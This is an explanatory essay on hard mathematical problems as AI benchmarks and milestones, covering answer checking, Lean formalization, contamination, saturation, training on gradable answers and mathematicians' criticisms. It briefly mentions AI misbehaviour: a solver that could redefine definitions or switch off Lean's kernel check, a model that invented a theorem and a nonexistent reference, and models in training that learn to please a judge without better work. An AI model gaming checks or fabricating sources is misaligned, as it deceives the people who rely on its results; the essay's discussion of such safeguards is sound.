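# Hard mathematical problems as tests and milestones for AI: why developers compete over them and who benefits from the solutions

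## What counts as a hard mathematical problem, and how answers are checked

AI developers use hard mathematical problems to compare their models and to show the public what the models can do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run new models on sets of difficult problems and publish the scores. In 2026 they also announced solutions to some of the best-known open problems in mathematics (precisely stated questions with no published answer). As recently as mid-2025, the headline result was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge settled the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, using unreleased internal Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and was arguably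 the most famous open problem in mathematics. Some people regard such problems as the best milestones available for AI, some call them the wrong target, and some welcome the solutions as long as mathematicians set the rules.

The idea of using machines to do mathematics is about as old as AI research. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. An essay in Boston Review lists this forecast with three others they made, about chess, music and psychotherapy. The deadlines passed, and a computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. Progress on the other three goals mostly stalled until the 2010s.

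Mathematicians have long compiled lists of problems for one another to solve. David Hilbert drew up 23 in connection with his lecture to the Paris congress of 1900. Paul Erdős posed problems throughout his career and often offered cash for an answer, with more for those he thought harder or more important. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Erdős's problems on a website, and Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, put the total at 1,217, of which 692 were then open. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. The Riemann hypothesis is on both Hilbert's list and Clay's. These lists suit AI developers because the problems are public and the people who chose them had no AI product in mind.

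### Four kinds of problem

Contest problems are the easiest to describe. The people who set them know the answers, and a very strong student can find those answers in hours. The IMO, for example, has six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemann-Bench* that the contest covers only algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and deliberately leaves out calculus. A contest problem therefore needs little advanced theory and often depends on one clever idea.

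Research-level problems with known answers come from mathematicians' own work. The solutions are usually unpublished, so a model cannot look them up. Garre and colleagues collected 25 such problems that had typically taken their authors weeks. One is to count the algebraic structures of a certain type that satisfy three conditions. The answer is a single number, but an expert estimated that reaching it from scratch would take 40 to 50 hours.

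Minor open problems have no known answer, in many cases because few people have looked for one. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which catalogs sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, contains thousands of unproved observations, and *OEIS Open* (2026) tests language models on 492 of them. Many of Erdős's questions are also minor open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of those solved by AI were obscure, had been forgotten until Bloom's website listed them, and were solved with straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

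Specialists have worked at length on famous open problems without solving them. Many papers had addressed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, before an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Bloom, who had earlier criticised the use of his website as a measure of AI progress, considers that solution and two others a turning point.

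Whether a problem is minor or famous is a matter of judgement, and fame reflects attention more directly than difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small adjustment to existing methods that everyone had missed. Experts can need a long time to tell whether a solution is such an adjustment or a new idea.

### Benchmarks and milestones

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators run AI systems under stated conditions and score them. A milestone is a single achievement, such as the solution of a famous problem, that people take as a sign of a new level of ability. A benchmark score counts failures as well as successes, and evaluators can test other models on the same tasks with the same budget. By contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom call an announced solution "a numerator without a denominator". Readers often cannot tell how many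 other problems the developer tried, what the attempts cost, or how far human experts steered the work.

The number of problems attempted is sometimes made public. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and that 63% of the 372 were fully solved. The model therefore produced some result for about 9% of the problems posed and a full solution for about 6%. These rates are remarkable for problems of this kind, but much lower than a reader who saw only the announced successes would guess.

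One advantage of milestones such as the Riemann hypothesis is that mathematicians agreed they mattered long before any developer had a reason to say so. With a benchmark, readers have to trust the people who assembled it that the problems are hard.

### Comparing an answer with a known number

The easiest way to check an answer is to compare it with one already known. FrontierMath, a benchmark introduced in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, works this way. OpenAI funded it, and expert mathematicians wrote original problems whose answers are definite values. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression, and receives one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as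 ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics.

This check takes seconds and requires no judgment, but nobody examines the reasoning. Garre and colleagues describe a model that misread the problem about algebraic structures, invented a theorem to fit its misreading, attributed it to a nonexistent reference, and arrived at 2²⁹⁹. The model missed the point because its number was wrong, and it would have scored if the same invented theorem had led to the right number.

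The answer key can also be wrong. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Earlier scores were based on a faulty key.

### Computing with an exhibited object

An open problem has no answer key, but for some open problems the answer would be an object that a computer can test directly. A simple illustration is finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8051. Someone working by hand might try dividing by each prime in turn, and would succeed only at the 23rd, 83. Checking the result takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051. (A sharper solver might avoid the search by noticing that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).) Researchers call this property, where an answer is hard to find but easy to check, the generator–verifier gap. For longer numbers, the work of searching by division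 grows far faster than the work of multiplying.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this gap, with three kinds of problem. In the first, a model tries to produce an object that nobody has found before, and a program tests whether it has all the required properties. In the second, the model tries to improve on a published record, for instance by finding a denser packing, and a program measures the improvement. In the third, the model proposes an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians know only as a long decimal, and a program compares the two to as many as 20 digits.

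Comparing decimals can mislead. The number e raised to the power π√163 matches a whole number to twelve decimal places but is not one. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a matching formula as a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it. The other two forms leave no such doubt if the checking program is correct.

The answer to a famous problem can also be easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture held that any polynomial map satisfying a certain condition on its derivatives can be undone by another polynomial map. In July 2026 Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. A mathematician can confirm such a counterexample by computing one determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

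Adamczewski and Bloom stress that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which no single object can supply. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, states that all of an infinite set of solutions to an equation lie on one line. A single solution elsewhere would have refuted it, but no number of solutions on the line could have proved it. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release. Evaluators who ask for an object also run the risk that it doesn't exist, in which case no model can succeed.

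### Checking a whole proof

Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it, and journals appoint referees to do so. This is difficult when proofs are long. In 1998 Thomas Hales completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. His proof used more than 100,000 lines of computer code. The referees worked on it for years and then, according to Boston Review, "became exhausted and quit", and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof after cutting the process short. Hales then led an eleven-year project to rewrite the whole argument in a form that a computer could verify.

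Referees notice things that a computer check does not cover. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on questions from mathematicians' own research, brought thirty reviewers together for two days in October 2026 to grade five AI systems' answers to ten problems. They graded exposition and attribution as well as correctness, and judged that only four of the ten solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cited earlier work adequately. The drawback is that the organisers need a fresh panel's time for every new round.

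The alternative is formal proof. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe a formal system as a symbolic language with a set of axioms and fixed rules of deduction. A proof then becomes a chain of permitted steps from the axioms to the theorem, and a machine can follow it. Lean, the system that dominates work on AI and mathematics, is a programming language for writing such proofs. Formalization means rewriting an ordinary statement or proof in a language of this type. Here is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as a Lean statement:

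```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by sorry
```

The first line introduces a natural number n and assumes that it is even and greater than 2. The second states that n is the sum of two primes, p and q. A solver has to replace the word "sorry", which stands in for the missing proof, with steps that Lean accepts.

Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks each step of a proof against the rules. If it accepts a proof that contains no "sorry" and adds no axioms, the theorem as stated follows from Lean's standard axioms, however long the proof is and whether a person or a machine wrote it. A dishonest solver could still try to redefine "prime" or switch off the kernel's check. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. It requires the submitted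 statement and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy, and runs the entire proof through the kernel again.

None of this shows that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Without the condition 2 < n, the statement in the example would be false, because 2 is even and is not the sum of two primes. A model could then write a valid Lean disproof that has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

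*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements hosted by Google DeepMind, calls such slips misformalizations and counts 291 that contributors have fixed. Most were errors in translating the problem into Lean. Others came from the original wording, since mathematicians tend to leave obvious exceptions unsaid. When people tried to formalize Erdős problem 978, they found that the question needed several further conditions, and Bloom's website now carries a revised version. The Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 accidentally contained an extra assumption, but the AI system Aristotle happened to find a proof that did not use it.

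The risk that a formal statement differs from the original problem depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* rates the risk as relatively low for conjectures about integer sequences, which involve little beyond whole numbers and elementary operations, while a statement in modern geometry may rest on a long chain of definitions. The risk also depends on who wrote the statement and when. For the Jacobian conjecture, contributors to the Google DeepMind collection had written and reviewed a Lean version before anybody had a counterexample. OpenAI's October release offered less assurance. Of its results, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, which shows that the proof is correct for the formal statement, but Leech and colleagues noted on October 10 that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

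### Contamination and saturation

Even a sound check can give a misleading score if the test's answers, or close relatives of them, were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. In the simplest case, the model repeats a published solution. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from there to solutions that recombine known results in ways that would pass as legitimate research, and they concede that placing a given solution on it can be hard. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports an awkward case in which GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint.

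Evaluators can keep their problems private, but then outsiders cannot repeat the test, and some people still have access to the problems. OpenAI, for example, has seen part of FrontierMath. The evidence on whether this helped its models is mildly reassuring. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had held out from OpenAI and 25% of the others. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, though the difference is not statistically significant. Open problems rule out the simplest form of contamination, in which a model has already seen the answer, at least until someone publishes a solution.

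One mathematics benchmark after another has become saturated, meaning that leading systems score so high on it that it no longer separates them. Skuse starts with Google DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset of 2019, a set of automatically generated school exercises. GSM8K followed in 2021 with word problems for a bright middle-school pupil, and GPT-4 scored 92% on it a little over two years later. MATH, from the same year as GSM8K, used problems from high-school competitions, and a computer science PhD student scored about 40% on it.

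| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics Dataset | about 35% (2019) | over 90% (2023) |
| MATH | 5–7% (2021) | 94.8% (2024) |
| IMO | 28 of 42 points (2024) | 35 of 42 points (2025) |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | under 2% (2024) | 87% (mid-2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | under 10% (early 2026) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

AI systems also score near the maximum on other contest problems. Garre and colleagues cite a score of 99.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini on the 2025 edition of a qualifying exam for the American olympiad. *Formal Conjectures* reports that systems now routinely solve over 99% of miniF2F, a set of contest problems written in formal languages.

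FrontierMath was supposed to stay difficult for longer. Garre and colleagues report that the first models to attempt it solved under 2% of its problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points ...*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the lower tiers and 88% on Tier 4 by mid-2026, up from under 10% on Tier 4 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, at the start of the year. Corrections to the answer key explain only part of that jump. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, but a model that had solved four of about fifty would have scored below 40% even if every correction had favored it.

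In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 and described the benchmark as saturated. That corresponds to 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. The next model can improve on it by only one problem, and evaluators who want a harder test have turned to unsolved problems.

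## Why developers and evaluators choose hard mathematics

In *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, an April 2026 episode of OpenAI's podcast, the host asked why it mattered that a model could do mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck, a former Princeton professor who evaluates OpenAI's models on difficult problems, began by saying that mathematics is convenient for testing because everyone agrees on what a question is asking and, below research level, on whether an answer is right. He said this had made it "the perfect benchmark" for four years, though he thought models had by then more or less exhausted its use as a test.

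Bubeck's main argument is that a proof can take days, weeks or years of thinking, and one wrong step destroys it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never checks its work will complete a 10-step argument about 90% of the time, a 100-step argument 37% of the time, and a 500-step argument less than 1% of the time. A model that finishes long proofs must therefore make very few mistakes or catch the ones it makes. Bubeck hopes that a model that learns to correct itself in mathematics will do the same in other fields. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he compares this to schools, which teach mathematics to train logical thinking even though many students will never prove a theorem.

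OpenAI (2026) made a similar argument when it announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May. The company wrote that a model that can keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant areas of knowledge should also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Bubeck's argument applies to any long proof, including one that a model could have read in a textbook. Unsolved problems remove that possibility. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced a benchmark, initially with 14 questions, that consists only of questions professional mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. The mathematicians who contributed the questions guessed how long the best-qualified person would have to work full time for an even chance of solving each one. Their guesses ran from a few weeks to ten years, and some warned that the figures might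 be no better than noise.

The contributors also rated how much a solution would matter. The scale runs from a result of moderate interest within a subfield to a breakthrough, such as an algorithm for deciding whether a knot's unknotting number is one (roughly, whether passing the string through itself once can undo the knot). Such a benchmark is hard to saturate because mathematicians can keep supplying harder problems.

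A program written for each problem in Epoch AI's benchmark checks any proposed answer, so developers cannot simply announce a success. Epoch AI sells access to these programs to anyone, although OpenAI was at one point the only customer. When somebody solves a problem, Epoch AI removes it to prevent contamination. As a result, models tested at different times face different problems, and their scores are not comparable. Epoch AI's stated aim is to learn whether AI can solve problems of a given difficulty and importance at all. It also writes in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that it hopes to supply a "denominator" for the successes that developers announce.

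Famous problems are also useful because people outside mathematics have heard of them and experts said in advance which ones were important. On April 16, 2026, Thomas Bloom published a list of ten Erdős problems, partly to correct the impression that everything Erdős asked was trivial. The list included the unit distance problem, and OpenAI announced a solution about a month later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long campaigned on the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis in remarks quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that it was the problem people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign, whereas one could suspect that the other famous problems AI had solved just happened to suit it.

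Naming a problem in advance matters because problems tend to look easier once solved. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in early 2026 that the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be to look at the finished proof, but that judging AI's work this way invites people to raise the standard after AI has met it. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, thinks people have been raising it for years. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he recalls people saying that a model that could talk would never do mathematics, and later that one that could do contest problems would never do research.

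Even a failed attempt at a famous problem can be informative. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant solutions lie on the line where the hypothesis places them all, up from the 41.6% that mathematicians had reached over several decades. Anthropic presented the result as an example of its models' rapid improvement in mathematics, and said it did not expect the same techniques to settle the hypothesis. Google has also reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

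### A counterexample that a reader can check

The Jacobian conjecture shows that a reader sometimes has to take very little on trust. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, with each new number computed by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is built from its derivatives. Near any point where this determinant is not zero, the map is reversible, meaning that no two nearby points land on the same spot. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map. With one variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial whose derivative is a nonzero constant is a straight line, ax + b.

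Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives Alpöge's three-variable map. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

```text
first:   (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
second:  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
third:   2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

To check it, a reader first works out the nine derivatives (three coordinates, each with respect to x, y and z) and takes the determinant of the resulting 3 × 3 table. All the terms cancel except the constant −2, so the map meets the conjecture's condition. This is tedious by hand, but a computer algebra program does it immediately. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes short code for it.

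The reader then needs two points with the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4), almost every term vanishes and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Because both points have the same image, the map has no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions and therefore in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote.

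Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For a general map of this degree, the determinant could have more than 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which have to cancel, but the three polynomials have a total of only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded from a similar count that brute force was highly unlikely to have found the example.

He also explained why it works. The product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one is a cubic. If the cubic has three different roots, any one of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. But as long as the linear factor's root differs from the other two, a small change in the factors moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. Once a suitable condition fixes the scale of the two factors, multiplication can therefore be reversed near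 a given pair of factors but not overall. The remaining step is to reduce the construction to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this step by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the same day as Alpöge's announcement, independently confirmed the map in Isabelle, a proof-checking system separate from Lean. Memorization is unlikely to explain the discovery, because when Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude a couple of days later what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, Claude replied that no counterexample had been found.

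### A proof that experts had to read

The unit distance problem has no such short check. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. In that grid, each point away from the edge also has 12 others at distance 5, four along the axes and eight diagonally, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five reduces these distances to 1, which gives about 6n pairs.

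Erdős got the count up to n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, by choosing the best distance for each n. The exponent is above 1 but approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In 1982 he offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and later $500. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the count cannot grow faster than n^(4/3), and nobody has improved on that exponent since.

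OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed ε > 0 there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. The original proof did not give a value for ε, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon found one. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) gives the new exponent as 1.014114. The gain is small in practice, since the extra factor of n^0.014114 reaches ten only when n is around 10⁷¹. But the result disproves Erdős's conjecture, which was about the rate of growth in the long run.

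The proof starts from Erdős's grid, whose points can be treated as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of larger and larger number systems. In the system of size f, each number corresponds to a list of f complex coordinates, and some numbers have absolute value exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of those to any point moves it by exactly one unit in each coordinate. The proof takes all the points in a bounded region and keeps only one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane with many pairs still one unit apart. If there are at most Aᶠ points and at least Bᶠ such pairs, with B larger than A, then the number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, which is above 1 and does not shrink as f grows. The hard part is to show that suitable number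 systems exist at ever larger sizes, and the model did this using a theory that Golod and Shafarevich developed in the 1960s.

Nine outside mathematicians examined the proof and published a shorter version with comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had asked Litt, one of the nine, to check the proof because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich theory, and he writes that he was soon convinced. The model had used many ordinary primes to build its number systems, but the group simplified the argument after Sawin saw that one was enough. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the check went smoothly because the final argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to work through a longer one. Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory for a detailed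 assessment and comments instead on what the proof shows about AI.

There is now a computer check as well. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two earlier theorems. Its authors compared both theorems with the original publications by hand. A separate Lean version of about 33,000 lines assumes the same two theorems.

Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and in his view no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. He first understood that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had disproved it, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, while he could imagine a computer reaching a counterexample by trying many things. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the unit distance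 problem, the hints might include "look for a counterexample" and then advice to try number systems of increasing size. He guesses that the full list would be fairly short. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine could have found the counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a reason to.

I find these comments compatible with OpenAI's account of the result as a milestone.

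### Training on answers that a program can grade

Problems with checkable answers are also useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model try a task, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can compare the model's final answer to a math problem with the known one. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and the program gives the two correct attempts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25. One common method weights each attempt by the distance between its reward and this average, so training makes each correct attempt more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong attempt less likely with a weight of 0.25.

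Over many thousands of training problems, habits that lead to correct answers, such as rechecking a step or dropping an approach that isn't working, become more common without anyone having to write down what good reasoning looks like. Essays and business plans are harder to use this way because a person or another model has to judge them, and a model in training can learn to get higher scores from the judge without doing better work.

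This method has limits within mathematics too. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so a famous open problem is of little use for training until a model is close to solving it. Developers need problems that the model can solve some of the time. The check also determines what the model learns, since a program that checks only the final number rewards lucky guesses too.

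According to Scientific American (2025), a three-person team at OpenAI began a few months before the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to use olympiad problems to train a model that could think for hours and write proofs. The team hoped the model would also learn to handle ambiguity and nuance, which matter in many tasks outside mathematics. Bubeck says that OpenAI's training techniques are general and that he expects similar progress in the other sciences. OpenAI described the model behind the unit distance proof as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics.

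### From mathematics to everything else

The case for mathematics is weakest where it infers general ability from mathematical ability. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI. This would cover a great deal, but not work whose quality nobody can test quickly. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

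Epoch AI raised the same doubt when it launched its benchmark of open problems. It said that mathematics, like chess and Go, might be unusually easy for AI because it has formal rules. It also warned that success on problems whose solutions can be checked automatically might not carry over even to other parts of mathematics.

Litt's interview contains evidence for both views. In early 2026 he found models strong at proving inequalities but not very good at number theory or algebraic geometry, so their ability seemed uneven even within mathematics. A few months later, a model used algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture. Litt also thought the main obstacle to mathematical research by AI was the same as in other jobs, that models could not carry out tasks that take a person six months. If he was right, models that can do long research projects in mathematics should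 also be getting better at long projects in other fields at about the same time.

The evidence should show whether training that makes a model better at hard mathematics also makes it better at long tasks that no program can grade, and by how much. The cleanest test would give extra mathematical training to one of two otherwise identical models and compare both on such tasks. Showing that each new model is better than the last at both would not be enough, because developers change the training data, the amount of computation and the training methods between models, and any of these changes could improve both abilities.

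## Why critics reject famous problems as targets for AI

Most critics of the race to solve famous problems accept that the solutions are correct but object to what the race does to mathematics. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, signed a declaration against it, and other mathematicians founded an association to resist AI companies. Checking a proof in Lean can show that a theorem is true, but not whether anyone learned something from the proof or whether the people who study the subject are better off for it.

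### Understanding as the product

Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that the product of mathematics is human understanding. He calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of research, a by-product that people mistake for the product. He takes the idea from the Fields medallist William Thurston, who compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. Someone could have that list and still know nothing about why the primes fall where they do.

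Collas describes research as a loop. Mathematicians use their understanding to decide which questions to ask and which definitions to make. They investigate those questions and prove theorems, which other mathematicians turn back into understanding by reading, simplifying and teaching them. He thinks AI is now strong at the part of the loop from investigation to theorem. He had seen no system choose good definitions, though he would not bet against one learning to.

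Collas's main example is a set of ten open problems that OpenAI solved in August 2026 for roughly $2,000 each. He credits the company for publishing manuscripts with Lean certificates and for not claiming human authorship. But the manuscripts name nobody a reader could contact, invite to a seminar, or ask why the model took one direction and not another. Turning such results into something mathematicians can build on takes years, and the announcement included no money for that work. Collas calls this an externality, a burden that falls on people other than those who cause it.

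He also applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. A famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because nobody could solve it without some. A developer that wants only the solution may get it with much less understanding.

Thurston's own career shows that fast results can harm a field, even without AI, by driving people away while good questions remain. He began in the theory of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. He proved so much so quickly that within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay away. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Thurston insisted that plenty remained to be understood. This is his own account, and it covers only one field.

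By Collas's account, though, a machine's proof takes away nothing that mathematicians already understood. The harm comes if money, jobs and students go where the most theorems are proved, and universities were already counting theorems before AI arrived. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, makes this point in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Collas largely agrees, and expects that AI will let a doctoral student spend an afternoon testing an idea that used to take months. Collas's argument is therefore a better case for paying people to understand proofs than for keeping AI away from famous problems.

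Timothy Gowers disputes the premise in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. He places himself among the many who do not put understanding first, and does not want anyone to call their temperament wrong. He agrees with the medallists that mathematics is in crisis. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him.

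Gowers illustrates what people gain from a problem they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, which says that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third. He wrote out the gaps between successive cubes, then the gaps between the gaps:

```text
cubes:         0   1   8   27   64   125
gaps:            1   7   19   37   61
second gaps:       6   12   18   24
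third gaps:          6    6    6
```

He found that the nth powers always end in a constant row, and the constant is n! (here 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not prove the theorem, but playing with it helped him understand the topic much better when he met it in class.

The story supports the critics' view that the attempt can be worth more than the answer. It also shows that a published answer need not spoil the attempt, since Gowers didn't know that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. A model's published solution would hurt a doctoral student more than a curious child, because the student needs a new result for a thesis.

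### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians value a proof because it gives a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. In principle, a reader can go through a proof alone, but only if it is intelligible and shareable. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 604 days.

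De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider the standard view that a formal proof is the ideal and a readable proof is a sketch of it. On this view, ordinary proofs establish their theorems despite gaps and small mistakes because someone could in principle expand them into formal ones.

The argument fails as a claim about truth, because a reader who runs Lean's kernel on a proof does not have to trust the developer. Collas regards this as the great advantage of mathematics over other fields. Anybody can check a published proof, whereas outsiders need the company's cooperation to check a benchmark score.

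The reader still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Collas cites a project whose team discovered halfway through that Lean had accepted a different theorem from the one they meant, because of a convention that functions return meaningless values outside their normal range. In Lean, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero. For a famous problem, however, people can examine the statement and its definitions without reading the proof.

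Mathematicians have accepted theorems before without following every step. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that regions sharing a border have different colors. Their proof used 1,200 hours of computing time. According to Boston Review, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought that accepting it would change the meaning of "proof", and the mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that nobody could gain personal understanding from an argument partly "hidden away in a box". No one seriously doubted the result, and Georges Gonthier later produced a formal version of the proof.

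Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives another precedent in his reply to the medallists, which Proofs and Prompts published alongside Doğan's. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, took decades and fills thousands of pages. No individual can fully absorb the proof, yet mathematicians use the result. Nguyen concludes that building on machine-made proofs would extend this practice.

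These precedents are good evidence that mathematicians can accept such a proof, but weaker evidence that they will come to understand it, because there may be nobody who knows the plan of a proof written by a model. Appel and Haken knew the plan of theirs, which was to reduce all possible maps to a finite list of configurations and have a computer check the list.

In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as finding the exact answer. *The Mathocalypse*, by Moshkovitz's husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes the messages she sent him that night. She complained that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that it used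 earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule this out.

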